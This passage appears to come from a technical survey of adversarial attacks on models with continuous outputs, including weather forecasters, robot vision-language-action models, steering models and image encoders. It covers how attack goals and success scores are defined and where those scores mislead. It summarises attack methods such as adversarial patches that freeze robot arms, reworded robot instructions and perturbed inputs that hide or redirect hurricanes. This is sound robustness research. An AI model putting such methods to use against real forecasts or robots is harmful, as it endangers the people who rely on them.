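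Hidden events are also harder to catch than invented ones. A weather service could have a physics-based model check every forecast of extreme weather. This might expose an invented hurricane, but a forecast that hides a real one wouldn't trigger the check.

The attack changes the finished grid, but a real attacker controls only raw measurements, which weather services first combine with data from many other sources. Imgrund and colleagues chose a small budget to allow for this, but did not carry out the attack on raw measurements.

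### Steering a forecast to a chosen state or track

A targeted attacker has to specify a complete output, which for a weather model means millions of numbers. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to make the 24-hour forecast of FourCastNet, another AI weather model, match the weather 120 hours ahead. They call this goal targeted, which fits the definition used here. An attacker might use such a forecast to make the authorities prepare for a heatwave that isn't coming.

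In the first experiment there is no perturbation budget, and the attacked forecast ends up closer to the target than to the true weather. This is weak evidence about the model's robustness, because an attacker with no limit could replace the starting state with the weather 96 hours later, and an accurate model would then predict the target. The more informative experiments restrict the attack to the temperature data, or to temperature within a region around South America. Even with these restrictions, the attack changes the forecast substantially.

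In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses a much simpler target, the track of a tropical cyclone. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a forecast, and a separate program searches it for cyclones and links their positions into a track. In one example, the attacker diverts Hurricane Maria's predicted track to a region with many oil refineries to profit from the market's reaction. The paper lists untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks as the three categories, which suggests that the division is gaining some acceptance. The paper's own attack is targeted with respect to the track but semi-targeted with respect to the forecast, since many different weather maps produce the same track.

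In tests on ten major storms, the attack produced about 65% of the target tracks, while an adapted general-purpose attack produced 4%. When the attacker could edit GraphCast's forecast directly instead of its input, the rate was 75%. This rate was higher partly because GraphCast would not produce some of the edited forecasts from any input within the budget.

For Hurricane Zeta, Deng and colleagues tried five goals:

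| Goal | Average distance from the original track | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the storm | – | Storm gone |
| Farthest track | 755 km | Storm gone, no new track |
| Second farthest | 480 km | Forecast follows the target at first, then leaves it |
| Second closest | 240 km | Counts as a success |
| Closest track | 180 km | Counts as a success |

Removing the storm is the least specific goal, because any forecast without a recognisable cyclone meets it. Moving the storm gets harder with distance, and the attack that targeted the farthest track did not meet its own success criterion. However, a forecast that omits a real hurricane could do more harm than one that misplaces it.

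The two successes are weak evidence that the attack works, because the unaltered forecast might also have passed. A track counts as a match if at least half of its positions lie within 2 degrees (about 220 km) of the predicted ones, and the closest target track was, on average, already within that distance of the original.

### Forecasts that give the attack away

Heinrich and colleagues warn that an untargeted attack may produce a forecast nobody believes. The weather experiments support this warning and show that a one-sided goal can have the same problem. Imgrund and colleagues hid the European heat wave of 2006 by minimising the predicted temperature, and the forecast then showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in the middle of summer. They suggest that the attacker could aim for a particular temperature instead. A band of normal summer temperatures would also work, and would leave the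 attack more freedom than a single value. Attacks that invent an extreme event can also go too far. The full budget allows 24.6 °C of extra warmth, which would make any forecaster suspicious, so an attacker does better to stop soon after the threshold for extreme weather, which takes about a third of the noise.

The shape of a cyclone's track can reveal an attack. Some versions of Deng and colleagues' attack produced tracks that zigzag across the ocean. The attack spreads each target position over neighbouring grid points to make the optimisation easier. If it spreads them too widely, the cyclone program finds several candidate positions and jumps between them. Deng and colleagues reduce the problem by discouraging changes far from the original and target tracks.

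Arif and colleagues make plausibility part of the attack's objective by adding penalties when any variable exceeds a set limit or when its values differ too much between neighbouring grid points. The penalties apply to the altered input and to every step before the final forecast. They act as inequality constraints, like those that define a semi-targeted goal, so the attack aims for one final state but only has to keep the earlier states within bounds.

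The altered input can also look wrong. Deng and colleagues let the attacker change each input variable by up to three standard deviations, a far larger budget than Imgrund and colleagues allow. Even so, an anomaly detector trained on clean data flagged only three of ten altered inputs at its most sensitive setting. Simply checking for values outside the recorded range might have worked better on some of them. The altered data included heights for one pressure level that exceeded the highest value in 285 recorded cyclones by about a third of the recorded range. Deng and colleagues call this a slight excess and suggest a smaller budget.

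An attacker's false output has to be more plausible when people have more time to check it. Forecasters can compare models for days before a storm arrives. A passenger in a car that suddenly turns has perhaps a second, so an attacker who wants a crash gains little from making the steering angle believable.

### Robots that freeze, flail or follow the attacker

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by taking a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputting the next movement. For a typical robot arm, the movement is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the state of the gripper. OpenVLA, a widely studied model, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a bin, so it is technically a classifier. But neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that makes the model predict a wrong bin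 may barely change the movement.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore define goals in terms of movement. The attacker places a small, colourful patch in the camera's view, and the budget is the area of the patch. They propose three goals:

- **Maximal action error.** For each number, the attacker finds the end of the allowed range that is farther from the correct action and pulls the output towards it. If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the attacker aims for −1. Wang and colleagues call this untargeted, which is right, although the algorithm computes a target along the way.
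- **Wrong direction.** The attacker makes the arm's direction of movement as different as possible from the correct one, measured by cosine similarity, and also rewards distance from the correct movement. They call this untargeted too.
- **Chosen movement.** The attacker picks values for some or all of the seven numbers. Wang and colleagues call this targeted and test it with the value 0, which stops movement along the chosen axes. If the attacker fixes only some of the numbers, the others remain free, so the goal is semi-targeted by its goal region.

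They compared these goals with a standard classification attack, which only pushes the output away from the correct bin. The results below are for attacks on the three position outputs in simulation, with action error given as a percentage of the largest possible error.

| Attack | Average action error | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Patch of random noise | – | 28.3% |
| Away from the correct bin | 11.4% | 99.5% |
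| Maximal action error | 17.9% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| No movement | – | 100% |

The new goals cause hardly more task failures than the old one, and the wrong-direction attack causes fewer. But failure rate doesn't distinguish an arm that freezes from one that swings wildly, and the difference matters to anyone standing next to it. Wang and colleagues designed the maximal-error goal because large movements are more dangerous. A saboteur who wants to stop a production line may prefer the frozen arm, which could pass for an ordinary fault.

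The task also determines which outputs are worth attacking. Freezing one of the three rotations caused 67.6% of tasks to fail, compared with at least 87% for any other single output. Wang and colleagues think the tasks seldom need this rotation. On a real robot arm, the maximal-error patch succeeded in over 43% of 100 trials.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their goal, which they call targeted, is to make the robot perform an action that the attacker has chosen, such as standing still. When the attacker has access only to the robot's predicted actions, the reported average success rate is 86% for patches made on a simulation-trained model and 79% for patches made on a model trained with real-world data.

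However, these rates seem to measure how often the robot failed its task, not how often it performed the action the attacker chose. The paper reports a "success rate" of 23.5% for a robot without any patch, the same as the failure rate that Wang and colleagues report for an unattacked robot. With a harmless picture in place of the patch, the rate is 39.5%. The attack does much more than distract the robot, but these figures don't show how precisely the attacker controls it. The competing black-box attack's rates of 42% and 39% are about the same as the harmless picture's.

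An attacker who knows little about the robot can instead target the model's internal representation of images. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, make patches that disrupt these embeddings without aiming for a specific action, and measure how many tasks fail. The attack works across different models and robots because it doesn't depend on a particular arm.

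Some newer robot models output real-valued movements directly, by starting from noise and refining it in several steps. According to *DRIFT* (2026), attacks designed for models with bins don't transfer directly to these newer models, probably because of this difference in output.

### How small errors add up

Robot models and step-by-step forecasts pose a difficulty that single predictions don't, because each output influences the next input. When a robot arm moves to the wrong place, the camera shows a different scene, and the model reacts to that scene.

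Suppose an attack shifts every movement of a robot arm by 2 millimetres. If the shifts alternate between left and right, the arm is never more than 2 millimetres off. If they all go left, it is 10 centimetres off after 50 steps and misses the cup it was reaching for. The average size of the error per step is the same in both cases. A real model may correct the drift, or the arm may end up in a position that wasn't in the training data, where the model makes larger errors.

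This could explain why the wrong-direction attack caused larger action errors than the classification attack but fewer failures. Wang and colleagues apparently measured action error on recorded images, where a wrong movement has no consequences, and failures in complete runs. Only the complete runs show whether errors accumulate or cancel out.

Two papers from 2026 define the goal over the whole run. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), the attacker places a patterned object in the robot's workspace to make its sequence of movements deviate strongly from the normal one and the task fail. The goal is untargeted because any failure counts. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the attacker rewords the instruction while preserving the original command. The attack succeeds only if the robot fails its own task and the run ends in a state that the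 attacker chose. This goal is untargeted for the task and targeted for the final state. It doesn't constrain the path, so an attacker who wants a knife in a particular drawer would accept any arm movement that puts it there.

The second paper also examines individual steps. It records the robot's images during an attacked run, then gives each image to the model with the original instruction and with an openly malicious one. Comparing the actions for the same image separates the effect of the attack at that step from the effects of earlier mistakes.

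Small changes to the atmosphere grow over time, which can help an attacker who targets weather forecasts. But in Deng and colleagues' long forecasts, GraphCast computes 38 steps from only two input states, so changing those states gives little control over the later part of a track. Weather services also issue new forecasts all the time. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker may have to keep altering the data until people have acted on the false forecast, because the next one could otherwise correct it.

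### Are models with several outputs easier to attack?

Most models in these experiments predict several related quantities, which may make them more vulnerable. *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?* (Choi, 2025) is a research proposal, without results, to test this on linear models, where the best attack can be computed exactly. The attacker wants to change the first of two outputs to a chosen value and leave the second unchanged. Choi hypothesizes that models that learn how their outputs are related predict better but are less robust.

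A short calculation suggests that the answer depends on the attack goal. Let the two outputs have weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and let the budget be Euclidean. To move the first output by $s$ without moving the second, the attacker can use only the part of $w_1$ that is perpendicular to $w_2$. This part has length $\sin\varphi$, so the smallest suitable perturbation has length

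$$\frac{s}{\sin\varphi}.$$

An untargeted attacker, who wants the largest total shift in both outputs, can achieve

$$\epsilon\sqrt{1 + |\cos\varphi|}$$

with a perturbation of length $\epsilon$.

If the outputs depend on the input in unrelated ways ($\varphi = 90°$), both attackers do as well as they would against a single output. At 30 degrees, Choi's attacker needs twice the perturbation, while the untargeted attacker causes a 37% larger shift. If the weight vectors are parallel, no attacker can move one output without the other. Reduced-rank regression, one of the methods Choi wants to test, makes the outputs depend on a limited number of shared input directions. If there is only one such direction, the weight vectors are always parallel. For Choi's attack goal, related outputs would then make the model harder to attack, contrary to the hypothesis. But training on several outputs may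 also change the lengths of the weight vectors, which could outweigh the effect of the angle.

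## When does a shift in the output count as a successful attack?

An attack's success rate depends on the tolerance, which is how far the output can shift before the attack counts as successful. Researchers have set it at 0.5 radians for a steering angle in fog, 2 degrees for a cyclone's position and 0.2 for a drowsiness estimate. Some avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the error itself, and others have built scores that don't need one, but these measures can also mislead.

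### Raw error

The simplest score is the model's error under attack. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) uses the average worst-case squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\, \sup_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big[f(X+\delta) - f^*(X)\big]^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the model, $f^*(X)$ is the true value for the original input and the average runs over inputs $X$. With a budget of zero this is the ordinary squared error. An inaccurate model therefore scores badly even if no attack can move its output.

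An average also doesn't show how much the deviation varies between images. After training on adversarial fog, one of the steering models in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* deviated by only 0.17 radians on average, well below the threshold of 0.5, but with a spread of 0.4. Deviations can't be negative, so a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ imply that the largest deviation is at least $m + s^2/m$. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, the fog shifted the steering angle by about 1.1 radians or more on at least one image. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) shows this variation by plotting the whole distribution of errors, with and without the attack.

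Percentages can also mislead. The same paper describes an attack that moves a steering angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees as a difference of 47.5%. If the car had been steering at −0.5 degrees, the same two-degree shift would have been 400%, and the percentage is undefined for a car going straight ahead.

If the attacker wants to shift the output in a particular direction, the score should be signed. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) points out that neither the absolute change in steering nor the distance from the original path can distinguish a swerve to the left from one to the right. *UniAda* counts a shift as positive if it is in the direction the attacker wants, and reports an average shift of 29.2 degrees for one driving model in simulation. A signed average is a poor score for an untargeted attack, though, because it would be zero if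 half the shifts were 30 degrees to the left and half were 30 degrees to the right.

### Success rates depend on the tolerance

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tests five attacks on three models whose steering output ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers count an attack as successful if it moves the output more than 0.3 from its clean value. They chose 0.3 partly because an error that large clearly sends the car the wrong way.

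For one road image they give all the outputs. The clean output is −0.04, and the five attacks shift it by 0.07, 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.72. The number of successes depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 0 of 5 |

A paper can avoid the choice by plotting the success rate against the tolerance, so that readers can apply their own. The plot also contains the average shift. If $s(\tau)$ is the share of attacks that shift the output by more than $\tau$, then

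$$\int_0^\infty s(\tau)\, d\tau = \text{average shift},$$

which is 0.40 for these five attacks.

The shift is probably 0.31 because the attack aims for an output exactly one tolerance away from the clean output. It isn't designed to shift the output further, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.35 even if it could have reached 0.5. To get a fair curve, researchers have to rerun the attack for every tolerance or use one that maximises the shift.

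A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the model's ordinary error. The three driving models have root mean square errors of 0.09 to 0.11. A model that always outputs "straight ahead" has an error of 0.21, only about twice as large, yet no attack on it can succeed because its output never changes.

### Counting only the extra error

*ReasonBreak*, which discounts the drift that occurs without an attack, measures error from the true value. With $d$ as the distance, $y$ as the true trajectory and $\delta_{\text{traj}}$ as the threshold, an attack succeeds if

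$$d\big(f(x'), y\big) - d\big(f(x), y\big) > \delta_{\text{traj}} .$$

If an attack succeeds only when it increases the model's error, one that improves the prediction doesn't count. But this criterion can miss shifts that cross the true value. If a model steers 2 degrees too far left and an attack makes it steer 2 degrees too far right, the output moves by 4 degrees but the size of the error doesn't change.

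For whole drives in simulation, *ReasonBreak* counts an attack as successful only if the average extra error exceeds the threshold over some stretch of consecutive steps with a set minimum length. An average over the whole drive could hide a late failure, and a single bad step could be noise. But a longer drive contains more such stretches, so it is more likely that one exceeds the threshold by chance. Repeating the drive without an attack and scoring the repeats the same way would show how often that happens.

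The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In tests on single scenes, *ReasonBreak* garbles the written instruction in many random ways and counts a success if any version works. If each version had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one of 40 would work about 55% of the time. In the simulated drives, the attacker gets one random version per step. So the success rates for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 model, 34% on single scenes and 72% in drives, aren't comparable.

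### Scores for performance and deformation

Heinrich and colleagues argue that a targeted attack can do harm by bringing the forecast close to the attacker's target, or by missing the target but still making the forecast much less accurate. They score robustness to each kind of harm from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

Let $E$ be the root mean square error of the clean forecast and $E'$ the error under attack. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the root mean square distances from the target before and after the attack. The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) and the Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) are

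$$\text{PRS} = \min\big\{e^{\,1 - E'/E},\, 1\big\}, \qquad \text{DRS} = \min\big\{e^{\,1 - D/D'},\, 1\big\}.$$

Heinrich and colleagues add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For a semi-targeted attack with a band, $D$ and $D'$ measure only how far the forecast lies outside the band. If the band is 0.5 to 0.7, an hour with a forecast of 0.4 contributes a distance of 0.1, and an hour with a forecast of 0.6 contributes nothing.

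The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) combines the two:

$$\text{TARS}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\, \frac{\text{PRS} \cdot \text{DRS}}{\beta^2\, \text{PRS} + \text{DRS}} .$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the DRS.

Suppose an attack on an eight-hour forecast doubles the error from 5% to 10% of capacity, but reduces the forecast's distance from the attacker's target only from 20% to 18%. The PRS is $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and the DRS is $e^{1-20/18} = 0.89$. The TARS is 0.52, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average. With $\beta = 2$ the TARS rises to 0.70, because the DRS gets more weight and is high when the forecast moves little towards the target.

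An attack with the two scores swapped, a PRS of 0.89 and a DRS of 0.37, also has a TARS of 0.52 at $\beta = 1$. This attack halved the distance to the target but barely increased the error. A grid operator would want to know which of the two attacks happened, so a paper that reports the TARS should also report the PRS and DRS. Heinrich and colleagues report all three, and they recommend a separate score for every target and band that a real attacker might choose.

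### Where these scores mislead

The PRS measures the rise in error relative to the model's error without an attack, so an accurate model can get a bad score even if its error rises only slightly. If an attack raises one model's error from 1% to 3% of capacity, the PRS is 0.14. If it raises another's from 10% to 15%, the PRS is 0.61. By this score, the second model looks far more robust, even though its error under attack is five times as large. If the clean forecast is perfect, any noticeable shift gives a PRS of practically zero.

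The cap at 1 also biases the average PRS, because a forecast that improves under attack scores no higher than one that stays the same. Suppose two forecasts have errors of 4% and 6%, and random noise swaps them. The average error is unchanged, but the scores are 0.61 and 1, for an average PRS of 0.80. This effect appears in Heinrich and colleagues' results for their model of all of Germany, where random noise barely changed the average error, from 5.24% to 5.22%, yet the average PRS was 0.93.

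The DRS also depends on the starting point. An attack that cuts the distance to the target from 40% to 10% gets a DRS of 0.05, which suggests near-total success, while one that cuts it from 12% to 9% gets 0.72, even though it ends up closer to the target. The DRS has no tolerance $\kappa$ around the target, so it can't be used to determine whether either forecast would serve the attacker's purpose.

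A worse problem arises when the clean forecast already lies in the attacker's band. Then $D = 0$, the exponential is $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and the cap reduces it to a DRS of 1 whatever the attack does. That score indicates a complete failure, even if the forecast stays in the band as the attacker wants. This may explain why the Germany model without adversarial training had an average DRS of 0.59 for the lowest band, from 0 to 0.25, but at most 0.18 for the other three. Many clean forecasts were probably already in the lowest band.

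Studies of classifiers usually compute the success rate only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* does. For a semi-targeted attack, one can likewise leave out every input whose clean output is already in the goal region, and state how many inputs remain.

### Measures for encoders without labels

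One encoder's embedding distances may be ten times another's simply because its vectors are longer. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare the shift an attack causes with the distances between embeddings of ordinary images. They propose six measures that need neither labels nor a downstream task.

Let $z_i$ be the clean embedding of image $i$, $\hat z_i$ its embedding after an untargeted attack, and $\hat z_{i \to j}$ its embedding after an attack that tries to match image $j$. Three measures concern untargeted attacks:

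- The **universal quantile** is the share of random image pairs whose embeddings are no farther apart than $\hat z_i$ is from $z_i$. At 99%, the attack has moved the embedding at least as far as the distance between 99% of unrelated pairs.
- The **breakaway risk** is the probability that $\hat z_i$ is closer to the embedding of a random other image than to $z_i$.
- **Nearest-neighbour accuracy** is the share of attacked images whose closest clean embedding is still their own.

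The other three concern targeted attacks:

- The **relative quantile** is the ratio $\rho = d(\hat z_{i\to j}, z_j) / d(z_i, z_j)$, the share of the original distance that remains. It is 1 if the attack made no progress and 0 if it matched the target exactly.
- The **overlap risk** is the probability that image $j$, altered to look like $i$, ends up closer to $z_i$ than image $i$ does after being altered to look like $j$.
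- The **adversarial margin** is the difference between these two distances, divided by $d(z_i, z_j)$. A negative margin means overlap.

For example, suppose a cat's embedding is at 0 on a line and a dog's is at 10. One attack moves the cat to 6, and another moves the dog to 3. The cat's relative quantile is 0.4, because 4 of the original 10 units between it and the dog's clean embedding remain. The altered dog is 3 units from the cat's clean embedding and the altered cat is 6 units from it, so the two overlap, with a margin of $(3-6)/10 = -0.3$.

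The relative quantile $\rho$ is a ratio of distances, despite its name, and it contains the same information as the DRS. With Euclidean distance, $\text{DRS} = e^{1 - 1/\rho}$ whenever the attack makes progress. In the wind example, $\rho$ is 18/20, or 0.9. The relative quantile is easier to interpret because it involves no exponential.

The measures for untargeted attacks can seem to contradict each other. For the encoder MoCo v2, ten attack steps typically moved an embedding farther than 99% of random pairs are apart, but the breakaway risk after 25 steps was only 0.25%. Both can be true if the attack pushes embeddings out of the region where ordinary images lie. Suppose it moves an embedding by a distance $s$ at right angles to the line between images $i$ and $j$. By Pythagoras,

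$$d(\hat z_i, z_j)^2 = s^2 + d(z_i, z_j)^2 > s^2 ,$$

so the altered image stays closer to its own original than to image $j$, however large $s$ is. A downstream classifier that meets such a remote embedding may still output nonsense. A low breakaway risk therefore means that the attack rarely makes one image resemble a random other one, and doesn't rule out other damage.

Even a small breakaway risk can matter in a search engine. At a risk of 0.25%, about 25 of 10,000 images are closer to the attacked output than the original is, and the nearest-neighbour accuracy of MoCo v2 was zero.

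None of the six measures reliably predicts how an attack will affect a downstream task. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned MoCo v3 on attacked images, the overlap risk fell from 63% to below 10%, but the success rate of attacks that make cats look like dogs to the model, and vice versa, rose from 90% to about 95%. If the downstream task is known, it is better to also measure the attack's effect on that task directly. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), which studies chest X-rays, reports both the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings and how well a classifier still separates the diseases.

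### Measures proposed in 2026

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, start from five properties that a measure for embeddings of length 1 should have:

- It lies between 0 and 1, and higher means less robust.
- It never falls when more perturbations are allowed.
- It is 0 if every perturbed image has the same embedding as the original.
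- It is 1 if some of the embeddings spread out so evenly that they sum to zero.
- It doesn't change when all embeddings are rotated.

Liu and colleagues propose the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings as the measure, and it has all five properties. Half the largest distance between any two embeddings is a more obvious measure, but it lacks the fourth property. For example, three embeddings at 120 degrees to each other sum to zero, but this measure gives only 0.87, and an equivalent measure based on cosine similarity gives 0.75. The radius of the smallest ball is 1.

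The tests covered everyday edits such as compression and blurring, with five evenly spaced settings for each. Five samples are enough when an edit has only one parameter, but an attacker can change every pixel separately, so a handful of samples would miss the worst embeddings and make the ball meant to contain them too small.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) uses three measures: the average shift divided by the median distance between clean embeddings, the share of attacked images whose original is still among the ten nearest clean neighbours, and the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked embeddings. The third can miss serious damage. If an attack gave cat images dog-like embeddings and dog images cat-like ones, the overall distribution might not change.

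Their main finding is that these measures can rank defences in the opposite order to accuracy under attack. The evidence comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits, and much of the disagreement seems to come from unequal tests. The accuracy ranking pits each network against the attack it was trained on. One of these attacks changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full budget, whereas FGSM changes all of them. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy to the first and 23 to FGSM. When every network faced FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy and relative shift gave the same ranking:

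| Training | Accuracy lost (points) | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 0.41 |
| On the weaker attack | 72 | 0.30 |
| On FGSM | 33 | 0.21 |

The measures still give different results for the weaker defence, which reduced the accuracy loss by about a sixth and the shift in the output by more than a quarter.

### Weak attacks make every score look good

All these scores describe the worst output that an attack found, which may not be the worst one possible, so a poor search makes the model look robust. Heinrich and colleagues' Germany model had a PRS of 0.93 under random noise but 0.05 under PGD with the same budget. Deng, Zheng and colleagues ran five attacks on their largest driving model. One, which used only five gradient steps, succeeded on 16% of images, while the other four each succeeded on at least 95%.

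Too few attack steps can even reverse a comparison between models. Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared six ResNet50 encoders trained without labels. After five steps of untargeted PGD, one of them, PixPro, appeared the most robust, with a universal quantile of 14%, compared with 44% to 81% for the other five. PixPro's quantile rose to 86% after ten steps, and after 50 steps it was 99.9% for all six encoders.

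Petrov and Kwiatkowska use a budget of 0.05 per pixel and steps of 0.001, so ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.01 from its random starting point, and the attack can't explore most of its budget. Heinrich and colleagues set the step size to $2\epsilon/T$, so that $T$ steps together can cross the whole allowed range. They also chose $T$ so that doubling it didn't make the attack more successful.

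Another check is to raise the budget. A larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows, so the worst case can't get milder. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska doubled the budget, PixPro's quantile after ten steps fell from 86% to 78%, a clear sign that the search was unfinished.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that a classifier still classifies correctly as the budget grows, and warns that any real attack only estimates this curve. For continuous outputs, each tolerance has its own curve. Both the success rate at a fixed budget and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation can be read from such a curve, although *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls these two ways of scoring incompatible. The median is the budget at which the success rate reaches 50%.

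Some papers summarize the curve by the area under it. *ARB4WM* (2026) does this for world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions. It divides the area by a fixed scale for each benchmark to make tasks comparable. But a model that performs poorly without an attack starts with a lower curve, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns against comparing these areas between models with different clean performance.

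### What a report should state

Each goal calls for its own score, and each score leaves something out:

| Goal | Suitable score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Success rate at several tolerances, with the clean error | The direction of the shift |
| Semi-targeted | Share of outputs that enter the goal region, among those that started outside | The damage done inside the region |
| Targeted | Share of outputs within $\kappa$ of the target, with the remaining distance | The error relative to the truth |
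| Untargeted, on an encoder | Universal quantile and nearest-neighbour accuracy | The effect on a particular task |
| Targeted, on an encoder | Relative quantile | Whether a classifier, or another encoder, sees the target |

To make any of these numbers interpretable, a paper has to state six things:

- **The goal**, written as a region of outputs. The word "targeted" alone could mean a chosen curve or any increase.
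- **The reference point**, which is the true value or the clean output for an untargeted attack and the target for a targeted one.
- **The distance**, in the output's own units where it has any.
- **The tolerance**, with a reason for it that comes from the application, such as the error at which a grid operator would have to switch on another power plant.
- **The budget**, including the norm and the scale of the inputs. A budget of 0.05 means one thing for pixels between 0 and 1 and another for standardised wind speeds.
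- **The number of steps**, together with the step size, the number of random restarts or queries, and the result of doubling the steps.

A complete statement of an attack's success can be short. For a steering model, it might read: "We maximised the change from the clean angle, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and 100 steps of 0.08/255. The angle moved by more than 2 degrees on 90% of images, more than 5 degrees on 60% and more than 10 degrees on 15%. Doubling the number of steps changed no rate by more than one percentage point." A reader who considers a 5-degree shift dangerous can use the 60% figure.

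## Does robustness to one attack goal imply robustness to the others?

Developers seldom know what an attacker will want from their model, and they can't test every possible target. A good result against one goal is more useful if they can also infer something from it about robustness to the others. In one case, that inference follows logically. Otherwise, we only know that robustness to one goal came with robustness to another in a particular experiment.

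### Limiting all movement limits every goal

Suppose that no perturbation within the budget can move the output by more than $\rho$ from the clean output:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le \rho \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}.$$

By the triangle inequality, this restricts all three kinds of attacker:

- An untargeted attacker can't raise the error above $\|f(x) - y\| + \rho$.
- A semi-targeted attacker fails if the whole goal region is more than $\rho$ away from the clean output.
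- A targeted attacker stays at least $\|f(x) - y_{\text{adv}}\| - \rho$ away from the target.

Suppose an attacker can move a wind forecast of 0.40 by at most $\rho = 0.05$. The attacker cannot push it into the band from 0.50 to 0.55, and if the target is 0.70, the forecast will still be at least 0.25 away. A target of 0.43 may still be reachable, because the limit does not rule out targets less than $\rho$ from the original forecast. A similar limit on an embedding $z$ also protects downstream tasks. If $z$ can move by at most $\rho$ in Euclidean distance, a score $w^\top z$ can change by at most $\rho\|w\|_2$.

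The reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier example with Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, the targeted attacker got only halfway to the target, so a test with this one target would make the model look robust even though the untargeted attacker caused a large shift. Robustness to targeted attacks rules out large shifts only if it holds for every distant target.

Experiments can't establish $\rho$ either, since only a certificate can exclude a better attack.

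### Training for stability

Stability regularisation, the remedy that Nguyen and Raff proposed for regression models, tries to reduce $\rho$ directly. In a simple form, training minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty on movement:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Adversarial training instead minimises the error under attack. For a linear model with residual $r$, the two quantities are

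$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adversarial training:} \quad & r^2 + 2\epsilon |r| \|w\|_* + \epsilon^2 \|w\|_*^2 \\
\text{stability regularisation:} \quad & r^2 + \lambda \epsilon^2 \|w\|_*^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The middle term of the first line is large when the model is already wrong, so adversarial training puts more weight on those inputs. For a linear model, the stability penalty is the same for every input. Computing it doesn't require a true value, so it is also suitable for encoders.

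Both methods make the model less sensitive, and a less sensitive model may fit the data worse. Suppose that the truth is $y = w_0 x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and that training adds a penalty of $\mu w^2$. The best weight is then

$$w = \frac{w_0}{1 + \mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the largest shift an attacker can cause falls by 9%, and the model leaves 0.8% of the variance in $y$ unexplained. With $\mu = 1$, the shift halves, but the unexplained share rises to 25%. The first small reduction in the shift loses little accuracy, and each further reduction loses more.

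### Nine attacks on wind power forecasts

In 2023, Heinrich and colleagues tested all three goals on two kinds of wind power model. The first, an LSTM, is a network that processes sequences step by step. It forecasts a single wind farm's output from predicted wind speeds and the farm's past 12 hours of generation. The researchers trained one for each of 10 Australian farms. The second, a convolutional neural network (CNN), is a design common in image recognition. It forecasts wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps. They trained one on each of eight subsets of the German data.

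The attacker could change each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues tested every model against an untargeted attack, four semi-targeted attacks (one for each quarter of the range from zero to full capacity) and four targeted attacks. Three of the target curves were plausible (rising, falling and constant), and the fourth was a zigzag that tested how freely an attacker can shape the forecast. For adversarial training, they used only examples from the untargeted attack.

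The table gives average errors as a percentage of capacity and the range of TARS values, where 1 means very robust and 0 very vulnerable.

| | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, adversarial training | CNN, ordinary training | CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 12.90% | 13.24% | 5.24% | 6.22% |
| Error under untargeted attack | 15.30% | 14.99% | 46.18% | 7.77% |
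| TARS, four ranges | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |
| TARS, four targets | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |

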